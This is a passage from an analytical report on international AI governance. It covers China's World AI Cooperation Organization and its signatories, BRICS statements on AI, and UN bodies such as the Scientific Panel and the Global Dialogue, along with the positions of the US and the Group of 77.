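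SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation: training, joint research and wider access to AI; matching countries that need AI products with suppliers; and supporting the UN. Interfax's list of functions, based on the Russian government's account, puts more weight on rules, including bringing technical standards closer together, helping systems work together and encouraging open-source development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several of its neighbours, gives the same three functions as Interfax.

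WAICO's emphasis seems to have shifted since Ma spoke in 2025. He expected it to start with guidelines, but capacity building now comes first. This makes it easier for governments to sign, because few object to training, while many would hesitate over common rules. The shift also makes WAICO less of a challenge to the OECD or the Hiroshima process. WAICO is not yet a rival in Morse and Keohane's sense, because it has made no rules that could conflict with an older body's.

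The organization may not cover military AI at all. Kazakhstan's government put a draft of the agreement online for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* describes the organization's aim as developing common approaches to governance, standards and safety "exclusively" for civilian purposes. The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention this limit.

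The official Chinese account and SESEC's summary explain the organisation's purposes but give no rules on voting, funding, entry into force or withdrawal. They also don't specify whether every member sits on the Council. These provisions determine how much control a sponsor has, as the AIIB's treaty showed.

If all 38 signatories had one vote each on the Council, China would need 19 others to pass anything by majority rule, and it could be outvoted. Under consensus, any member could block a decision, including China and small states such as Lesotho. Votes weighted by contributions would probably favour China heavily, because few other members could pay as much. Even with equal votes, the Secretariat would have good reason to avoid upsetting China if China, as host, provided most of its budget. Small members would have some influence if they could leave easily, because China would not want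 to lose them.

China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, in a decision published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Later that month, Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, so at least two of the 38 signatories had completed domestic approval by the end of November.

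That does not show that the treaty was in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ: WAICO* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. It also names China as the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original and records each state's approval. China and Russia both took a further step after signing, which suggests that for many states a signature alone does not create full membership, even though official accounts call every signatory a founding member.

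### Who signed and who did not

SESEC's list covers the first 37 signatories. The table keeps its regions, which place Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
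| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), which reports on a press briefing and does not name the newest member. In July, the ministry had described the 29 states at the ceremony as founders. China thus appears to have let states that joined later count as founders too, whereas the AIIB used a fixed deadline to hurry hesitant governments.

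Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan treated the signing as a major occasion and sent deputy prime ministers. Eight more governments signed at the end of July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats already posted to China signed for the other six, according to Fudan University. These low-key signings show how little effort joining could take, though they don't prove that the governments had little interest.

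No G7 country, EU member or any of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica has signed, which is unsurprising. The absences among developing countries are more interesting because the organisation is meant for them. India, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Thailand did not sign. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so quite a few governments attended without signing. Kazakhstan did sign, only a few weeks after joining Pax Silica.

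SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese science exchange centre that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks somewhat high, as recent estimates add up to about 3.3 billion people, or roughly 40% of the world. More than two fifths of them live in China.

WAICO's reach is more fairly compared with that of the seven initiatives that the UN Advisory Body surveyed in 2024. Only six of Africa's 54 states had joined any of the seven, while 13 have signed the WAICO agreement. In the UN's Asia-Pacific group, which excludes Russia, ten states had joined at least one of the seven and 15 have signed the agreement. Latin America and the Caribbean is an exception, with eight states in at least one of the seven and five in WAICO. These comparisons favour WAICO slightly, since it began later, when more governments were interested in AI. Even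 so, WAICO signed up more African and Asian states in two weeks than the seven earlier initiatives had in total.

### What China offers, and to whom

The most specific promise at the launch was 5,000 training places over five years. China Economic Review reports that Xi made the pledge to developing countries in general. Divided evenly among the roughly 130 countries usually counted as developing, the places would come to seven or eight per country each year. That would help a small ministry with no AI specialists but would hardly change a country's capacity to build or regulate AI. If China reserved the places for the other signatories, each would still get only about 27 a year.

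China also runs AI cooperation centres, including some for other groups of countries. It launched one for the BRICS states in 2024, two years before WAICO existed. A government that wants to work with Chinese laboratories may therefore be able to do so through one of these centres instead of WAICO.

Chinese finance also goes to countries that have not joined WAICO. AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, counts 77 countries with Chinese-financed AI projects. WAICO has only 37 signatories apart from China, so at least 40 of those countries had not signed as of early November. To make finance a reward for joining, China would have had to withdraw it from many countries that already receive it.

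AI models may be China's most valuable offer. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of theirs as open-weight models, which a ministry or university can run on its own machines without asking the developer and adapt to local languages. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, which appeals to governments that worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Nobody has to join WAICO to use these models.

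This could change if Beijing restricts foreign downloads of model weights, as press reports say it may. Countries would keep the models they already had but lose access to better ones released later, and within a year or two their copies might be well behind. If China exempted WAICO members, membership would carry a real benefit, and WAICO would begin to resemble the frontier club it is supposed to be an alternative to. A restriction would also show governments that Chinese openness depends on Chinese policy, and it would make the Initiative's opposition to technological monopolies harder to take seriously.

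Countries that download a large model also need advanced chips to run it for many users. In November 2026, the United States introduced special licensing requirements for five countries, including three WAICO signatories, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. All three had signed four months earlier, so the requirements cannot explain their decision. The requirements may make Chinese hardware more attractive to them now, if China has enough to spare. Other signatories, including Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Russia, face much tighter American restrictions and have fewer alternatives.

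Most members, then, gain little from joining that they could not get otherwise, but joining also seems to have few downsides for them. As in the earlier worked example, a state that can keep its other memberships and expects mild retaliation needs only a small benefit to sign.

### Competing explanations

Xi described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. According to Xinhua, he called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not be left to govern AI. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, but in the remarks Xinhua quotes he was arguing for including every country, and most countries have not joined.

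Decent evidence suggests that developing countries wanted something like this. By the Advisory Body's count, few of them had taken part in earlier arrangements. Among the governments that joined, Uzbekistan expects technology partnerships, outside expertise and advanced technology, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan wants to narrow its technology gap and have a forum for exchanging good practice. Both are asking for technology and skills more than for a vote on global rules, which fits WAICO's priorities. Neither government's statement shows that it was dissatisfied with the OECD or the G7. China also proposed the organisation, so the call that Xi was answering came at least partly from his own government.

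Arindrajit Basu's explanation is more political: WAICO serves as a caucus where members prepare common positions for the UN. The agreement's support for the UN is consistent with this, and Klerk.ru describes the UN as WAICO's "central platform". A caucus of 38 would hold about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, too few to pass a resolution or to block one that needs two thirds. China can also find supporters without WAICO, since its 2024 resolution on AI capacity building had more than 140 co-sponsors. The caucus would be more useful in drafting, because agreeing on wording with 38 governments in Shanghai could greatly reduce the negotiating China has to do in New York. WAICO has hardly begun to meet, and no public record yet shows its members preparing a joint position, so Basu's explanation is a reasonable prediction.

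Analysts at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) see WAICO mainly as a channel for Chinese technology. The best support for this view comes from the text. An organisation that matches buyers with suppliers will tend to help the member with the most to sell, and Xinhua puts the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion. Helping systems work together could have a similar effect. If most members already use Chinese models and cloud services, the cheapest common standard will probably be the one those products follow. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether WAICO will produce genuine pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

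Russia, another member, also has AI products to sell. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, told Interfax that taking part would help Russia promote them abroad, so Russia is unlikely to welcome a body that exists only to distribute Chinese ones. Countries can also import Chinese AI without supporting Chinese views on governance, and AidData's figure shows that the technology was spreading widely without WAICO's help. The CEIAS explanation would be much stronger if signatories began to buy more Chinese AI than similar countries that had stayed out, but it is too early for anyone to have measured that.

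The most critical view is that WAICO can do very little at present. SESEC wrote after the signing that the organisation had not settled its leadership or governance. In November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of "preparing" it and getting it running as an institution. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who praised China's leadership at the launch, spoke of WAICO's "potential" to become a leading institution.

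All this is normal for an organisation that was four months old. The AIIB's treaty took almost six months to enter into force after the first signing, so the bank's lending in its first autumn would have been a poor measure of it. But the AIIB had settled its capital and each founder's share before governments signed. When WAICO launched, the clearest public figure for China's planned contribution was 5,000 training places, which were also open to countries that did not join.

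## Is BRICS an AI governance bloc?

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies named after its first five members: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders adopted a joint statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 and promised in September 2026 to implement it, so they officially agree on AI rules. But the members of a governance bloc also belong to the same bodies, and the BRICS members do not. Seven have signed the WAICO agreement, India and the United Arab Emirates have joined Pax Silica, and Egypt and Saudi Arabia appear to have joined neither.

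### A group without a treaty

South Africa joined the original four members in 2011, followed by Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2024 and Indonesia in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *BRICS Summit 2026* (2026). That makes 11 members, but Saudi Arabia's status is unclear. The introduction to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), an Indian news site's copy of the latest summit text, refers to 11 members but names only ten, leaving out Saudi Arabia. *Los BRICS comprometidos con un mundo multipolar* (2026), a report by the Cuban news agency ACN, also puts the number at ten. Ten other states, including Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria and Viet Nam, had the looser status of partner country by the time of BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025).

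BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Leaders decide by consensus, and the member that holds the chair for the year organises the work. India's year in the chair involved more than 400 meetings in 30 cities. A chair can influence the agenda a good deal, but its successor may have other priorities, and BRICS has no permanent staff to carry a project forward.

The members have probably kept BRICS informal because a treaty would force them to settle how much say China should have. China's economy is larger than those of all the other members combined, so votes weighted by economic size would let it dominate, as it can in the AIIB. The five members at the time did sign a treaty for a specific purpose in 2014, when they founded the New Development Bank and took equal shares in it. BRICS members have made no comparable agreement on AI.

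### What the leaders agreed in Rio

In the Rio statement, BRICS leaders encourage open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government that wanted to keep its companies' models closed could still support the text. This commitment is weaker than the headline from Brazil's public news agency suggests, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025). Most of the statement's main demands have a similar qualification.

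| Subject | What the leaders want | What leaves members free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | AI governance through the UN system, without duplication | Regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks have "complementary roles" |
| Sovereignty | Every country's right to write its own AI rules | The leaders also want to avoid regulatory fragmentation |
| Technology | Wider access to AI and its critical components | No member promises to supply any |
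| Data | Access to good data for developing countries | Privacy, intellectual property and national security laws still apply |
| Intellectual property | Protection from unauthorised AI use, and fair payment | Governments must balance this against transparency and technology transfer |
| Open source | More open development and scientific cooperation | National policies come first |
| Standards | Standards that do not shut out small companies or developing economies | Governments, standards organisations and UN agencies all have a role |

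The members share some of these demands. All of them can support a larger role for the UN, where each has a vote, and none wants foreign governments to write its domestic rules. They also share a concern about access to technology, but their positions are very different. China makes advanced models and faces American chip controls, while Ethiopia needs more basic infrastructure before it could use many chips. The wording suits both because it is a request for other countries to remove barriers.

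Elsewhere the leaders seem to have chosen words that hide a disagreement. They want tools to flag disinformation quickly and rules on how people use AI to spread information, and they list "incitement of social unrest" among the dangers. Both a government worried about fake videos before an election and one that wanted to silence its critics could agree to this. The leaders also endorse fundamental rights without saying which governments fall short. They limited the guidelines to civilian uses, which leaves out military AI.

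BRICS members did not follow the passage on the UN for long. The leaders wrote that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". Later that month China proposed WAICO, which is outside the UN system, and six other BRICS members eventually signed its agreement. They can argue that WAICO supports the UN, since its agreement provides for that, but they still helped to found another global body a year after warning against more of them.

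BRICS leaders also addressed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They warned that it could worsen inequality and create new forms of dependence if only "a few actors" controlled it. They were objecting to the sort of control a frontier club would have. But they called only for responsible development and did not propose limits on who may build such systems or how. This may be because China could itself be one of those few actors.

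The partner countries Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba also endorsed the statement, according to D'Auria, writing for Brazil's BRICS chairmanship. Because the statement commits its supporters to so little, their endorsement is better evidence that the complaint is widely shared than that BRICS can get states to adopt a common policy.

### From Rio to New Delhi

The most visible joint project on AI, the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, dates from 2024, so it cannot have resulted from the Rio statement. Chinese state media have linked the two anyway. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) appears under a photograph of the centre's logo, taken in Shanghai that May. The centre seems to be more a Chinese project for other members than a project they run together.

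The New Development Bank would be an obvious source of money for data centres and power supplies. In Rio, BRICS leaders mentioned multilateral development banks as a way to reduce gaps in infrastructure, but did not name their own bank or set it a lending target. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) describes the 2026 declaration's AI content in detail and lists no loan programme for AI either. The bank may still lend for AI as part of ordinary digital or health projects, without a decision by BRICS leaders.

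India took over the chair in 2026. At the first big meeting of its year, held in New Delhi in May, foreign ministers could not agree on a joint declaration. India instead published BRICS's *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* (2026), which noted the differing views of "some members" on the Middle East, as Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) reports. The document still included a commitment to implement the Rio statement, according to NDTV (2026). Members that were divided over a war could agree on AI, probably because the AI passage required no immediate decision from them.

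The leaders did better in September, unanimously adopting a 140-point declaration. Its central commitment on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’*, was again to implement the Rio statement. The leaders congratulated India on its AI summit in February and acknowledged China's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They wanted AI to be more accessible, safer and more energy-efficient, and supported closer cooperation between their intellectual property offices. They also repeated, almost word for word, a Rio passage about AI models misrepresenting cultures that are scarce in the training data.

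Most of the new projects were at an early stage. The leaders noted a proposal for a shared collection of digital public infrastructure, meaning systems, such as digital identity and payments, that governments can build services on. They also backed a feasibility study for a high-speed network between members, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). A proposed fund for start-ups "remains conceptual", according to Abrar's *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (2026).

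None of these press accounts mentions WAICO, even though seven members had signed its agreement that summer. Indian newspapers would almost certainly have reported an endorsement by the leaders, because India had not joined. Praise for the Shanghai conference doesn't amount to an endorsement of WAICO, because China has held that conference every year since 2018 and proposed WAICO only much later.

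The omission contradicts a prediction in an Indian opinion article published a week after the signing. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), by a fellow at a think tank in Kochi, expected the summit to take up AI "under the banner of WAICO" and questioned whether India would still have enough influence. The worry was reasonable, since four of the five original members had joined WAICO. But India held the chair, and because decisions required consensus, it could keep out anything it disliked, however many other members wanted it.

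### Which side each member has joined

The table covers the 37 named signatories of the WAICO agreement. The unnamed 38th could be one of the states marked "no".

| BRICS member | Signed the WAICO agreement | Joined Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No |
| Egypt | No | No |
| Ethiopia | Yes | No |
| India | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No |
| Iran | Yes | No |
| Russia | Yes | No |
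| Saudi Arabia (status unclear) | No | No |
| South Africa | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes |

BRICS members are much more likely than other states to have joined WAICO. Besides China, which founded it, six of the ten BRICS members had signed, compared with 30 of the 182 UN members outside BRICS, or about 16%. Six of the ten BRICS partner countries had also signed. Many of the 182 are rich American allies that were never likely to join, which exaggerates the difference, but excluding them probably would not eliminate it.

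The same governments may have joined both BRICS and WAICO because of their ties with China, so shared membership does not show that BRICS led its members into WAICO. Brazil signed while it was expanding its dealings with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). Those dealings were bilateral and could have continued even if BRICS had never discussed AI.

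India and the UAE are the clearest evidence against treating BRICS as a bloc. In September both accepted a declaration calling for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem" within BRICS. Two months later both signed the San Francisco Declaration with the rest of Pax Silica's inner group. If that group aligns its export controls with Washington's, India and the UAE could end up denying fellow BRICS members the components that all of them said in Rio should be easier to obtain.

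The UAE is also at odds with Iran, a fellow member. The introduction to *BRICS Declaration 2026* singles out tension between the two as a difference the leaders had to work around. It is unproven that the UAE's support in the Iran conflict won it looser American chip curbs, but if it did, the UAE improved its access to AI by siding against another BRICS member.

Egypt and Saudi Arabia have committed less to either side. Neither is a known signatory of the WAICO agreement or a member of Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia belongs to GPAI, as do Brazil and India, and Indonesia is one of the Hiroshima Friends, so even some members aligned with China are open to Western arrangements.

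### Closer agreement in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is closer than BRICS to being an AI governance bloc. Its ten members are China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Belarus and four Central Asian states, and all except India have signed the WAICO agreement.

The SCO's promise of closer coordination on AI rules and technical standards is also nearer to China's position. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for governments to align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, The Week reports. BRICS leaders in Rio asked only for "interoperable standards and protocols", which would let national systems work together without making their rules more alike.

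The most likely reason for the difference is membership. Brazil, South Africa and the UAE belong to BRICS but not the SCO, while the SCO's Central Asian members depend heavily on Russia and China for trade and security. India belongs to both groups, though, and the SCO also works by consensus, so India at least did not block the stronger wording. It may have decided that a non-binding phrase was not worth a dispute. Not all SCO members avoid working with Washington, since Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica as well as WAICO.

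### How much BRICS coordinates

BRICS does not make AI rules in any practical sense. The Rio statement gives members guidelines to apply through "domestic or applicable international frameworks", but it sets no deadline, requires no progress reports and appoints nobody to check compliance. Even the G7's voluntary code for AI companies has a reporting system. BRICS has repeated its promise to implement the statement, but its leaders have not agreed what each government must change at home.

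The case for calling BRICS a coordinating body is stronger. In Rio its members pledged to seek a common position on the UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue on AI, and to promote their shared approach in other forums. Agreed wording can save diplomats time negotiating UN resolutions, and the reuse of the Rio wording in 2026 shows that members treat it as a common text. But the 11 members have less than 6% of the votes in the General Assembly, so they need support from many other states, which gives them another reason to prefer broad demands.

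Cybercrime is a rare case of a member acting soon after a BRICS declaration. In September the leaders encouraged governments to sign the UN cybercrime treaty, and Sandeep Shukla, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Hindustan Times, pointed out that India, the host, had not signed. India signed within two weeks, but a dozen other states signed around the same time, so BRICS may have made no difference. No member has taken a comparable step on AI that can be traced to the Rio statement.

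BRICS mostly gives its members a way to complain together about unequal access and Western control, with some coordination where it requires little of them. China takes the chair in 2027, according to NDTV, and Xi has indicated that WAICO wants to work with BRICS. If the 2027 declaration endorsed WAICO, that would be a real change, because India would have to agree.

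## Does the United Nations unite the camps or give them another place to compete?

Governments outside both the G7 and Pax Silica still have a vote in the UN General Assembly equal to that of the United States or China. That equal vote is the main reason developing countries prefer the UN for AI. Their largest negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 and China, has 134 members. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, adds that talks on AI are legitimate only if those countries have an equal voice.

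The UN has no chips or models, and very little authority over the companies that have them. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but China and the United States can each veto them. When the Council debated AI in September 2025, states disagreed about whether it should have a role in governing the technology, according to the Stimson Center.

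Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The other 191 UN members have 99% of the votes in the General Assembly but only about a tenth of that computing power. They could pass a text on AI, but it might change little, as happened with the text on the internet that the majority passed in Dubai in 2012.

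### Four texts and two new bodies

The General Assembly adopted its main AI texts without a vote.

| Text | Date | Who led it | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI resolution | March 2024 | United States | To promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Capacity-building resolution | July 2024 | China | To help developing countries get the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use and govern AI |
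| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, as facilitators | To set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, among many other digital commitments |
| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as facilitators | To create both bodies and settle how they work |

Each of the two 2024 resolutions reflects its sponsor's interests. The American one puts more weight on human rights, while the Chinese one asks for business conditions that do not discriminate between countries, which is useful to China because it faces chip controls. Basu adds that the Chinese text ties AI to national sovereignty. But the resolutions do not contradict each other, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. In 2024 the two powers competed much more for credit for leading UN work on AI than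 over what the UN should recommend.

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital policy, including internet access, data and online safety. In it, governments promised a panel and a dialogue, following the UN Advisory Body's recommendations. They also asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building.

Resolution 79/325 then fulfilled the promise by creating two institutions, neither of which can make rules, license models or inspect laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise existing research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society "share best practices and lessons learned", according to the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

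### Washington's objection

The Biden administration sponsored the first resolution, but the Trump administration opposes the bodies that followed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The US government also called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" in a statement to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security.

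The United States let the Assembly create the two bodies by consensus that August, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Eight days later, at the New Delhi summit, Kratsios again rejected global governance and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

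Neither body controls anything, so the American objection is wrong if taken literally. A weaker version is more reasonable, because an official scientific assessment can influence later rules, and the United States would have only one vote on what governments did with it. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House worries Russia and China could shape global standards. The administration has not refused all cooperation. It signed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, and a State Department official was later open to coordinating on specific harms.

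Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that the United States had called a vote. Speaking for the Group, Uruguay's representative asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly, and Iran's representative said these countries must be heard. Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the worry about sovereignty when the Panel's report came out. He argued that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments will have over the result (United Nations, 2026).

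The developing countries were not asking for centralised control either. In Geneva the G77 insisted on "full respect for national sovereignty", national circumstances and each government's freedom to choose its own policies. The United States and the G77 disagree mainly about whether the UN should discuss AI governance at all.

The United States found almost no support among its partners, and it could not use Pax Silica as a voting bloc at the UN, whatever the group is becoming on supply chains. The EU welcomed the Panel in a statement also made on behalf of Australia, Israel and South Korea, three of the seven original Pax Silica signatories. A fourth, the United Kingdom, asked only that the Panel agree on its working methods and publish them. Ukraine joined the EU's statement but abstained in the vote because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions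 and managed a state-owned bank.

### The Panel's first report

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel, and the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. Guterres stressed in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their term runs until February 2029. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

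The Panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The main difficulty it describes is that governments need evidence to act well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

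The report also discusses inequality at length, and governments can choose which parts to quote. The Group of 77 told the Geneva meeting that the Panel had confirmed developing countries' concerns about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. The group did not mention catastrophic harm. A shared set of facts may still be useful, but it has not yet led governments to agree on priorities.

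The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the Panel harder to attack but leaves every difficult choice to governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the Group of 77, explains that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He cites climate change and biodiversity as fields where balancing these needs has helped governments act together.

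### From Geneva to New York

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to the co-chairs' summary reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives nearly 170 countries and more than 4,200 participants. Both sets of figures are far above the attendance at any G7 or Pax Silica meeting. The United States attended, but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Konstantinos Komaitis thought both leading powers were reluctant to commit themselves to anything collective.

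The clearest division in the preparations was between governments and most other groups, rather than between Washington and Beijing. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most others put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since a ministry without AI specialists has an immediate problem that the UN might help to solve. A forum in which governments make the decisions will therefore probably favour development, whatever the Panel finds about risk.

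Human rights also divided governments, but again not neatly by camp. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye or Japan, even though Japan is a G7 member and a founder of Pax Silica. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay did so when speaking for itself, but left human rights out of the statement it delivered for the 134 countries of the Group of 77. The most likely explanation is that a bloc of that size could not agree on the wording.

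In September the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI can do a great deal for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Closing the divides in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment.
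- Governments and developers must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would dispute any of this, and they did not have to negotiate the summary, because it is the co-chairs' own account. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the underlying problem is that universal membership makes the process legitimate but pulls agreement towards the lowest common denominator. The contributors to EJIL: Talk! think real commitments are most likely on access to technology. They found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI as a threat to peace.

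The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which that source places in September 2027 but Tanner and colleagues place in May. The General Assembly has given the Dialogue no mandate beyond the New York session, so governments will soon have to decide whether to continue it.

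Before Geneva, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested to them a more ambitious set of six outputs over the first two sessions, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Such a framework would bring the UN's work much closer to that of a frontier club. It would also need help from the developers, most of whom are American or Chinese.

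### A caucus led by China and Zambia

China has organised its supporters inside the UN more thoroughly than the United States has. In December 2024, China and Zambia founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, and representatives of more than 80 countries attended the first meeting, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. Any set of UN members can form a group of friends, which is an informal caucus. This one grew out of the July 2024 resolution. Basu says the Group tabled that resolution, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says a smaller core group did so before the Group existed.

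By May 2026 the Group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China. Fu (2026) says in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that the workshops brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states in total, an average of fewer than 70 each. That is a modest amount of training, and the Group's political work may matter more. Fu wanted the Group to "advance" the Panel and the Dialogue, and in Geneva the Group made its own joint statement, which also left out human rights.

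The Group therefore already does some of what Basu expects WAICO to do, with more than twice as many countries and no treaty to sign. Like WAICO, it is easy to join because it focuses on training. Zambia's UN mission has used its position as co-chair to call for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, which the United States could also have offered. China has gained influence at the UN partly through its own effort and partly because the United States has stopped competing for the role it took in March 2024.

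### Would the leading states accept an agency or pay for a fund?

Some proposals would give the UN more than an annual report and a meeting. The most demanding calls for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Guterres spoke favourably of the idea in 2023. In 2024 the UN Advisory Body did not recommend such an agency, but it thought governments might need an institution with the power to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

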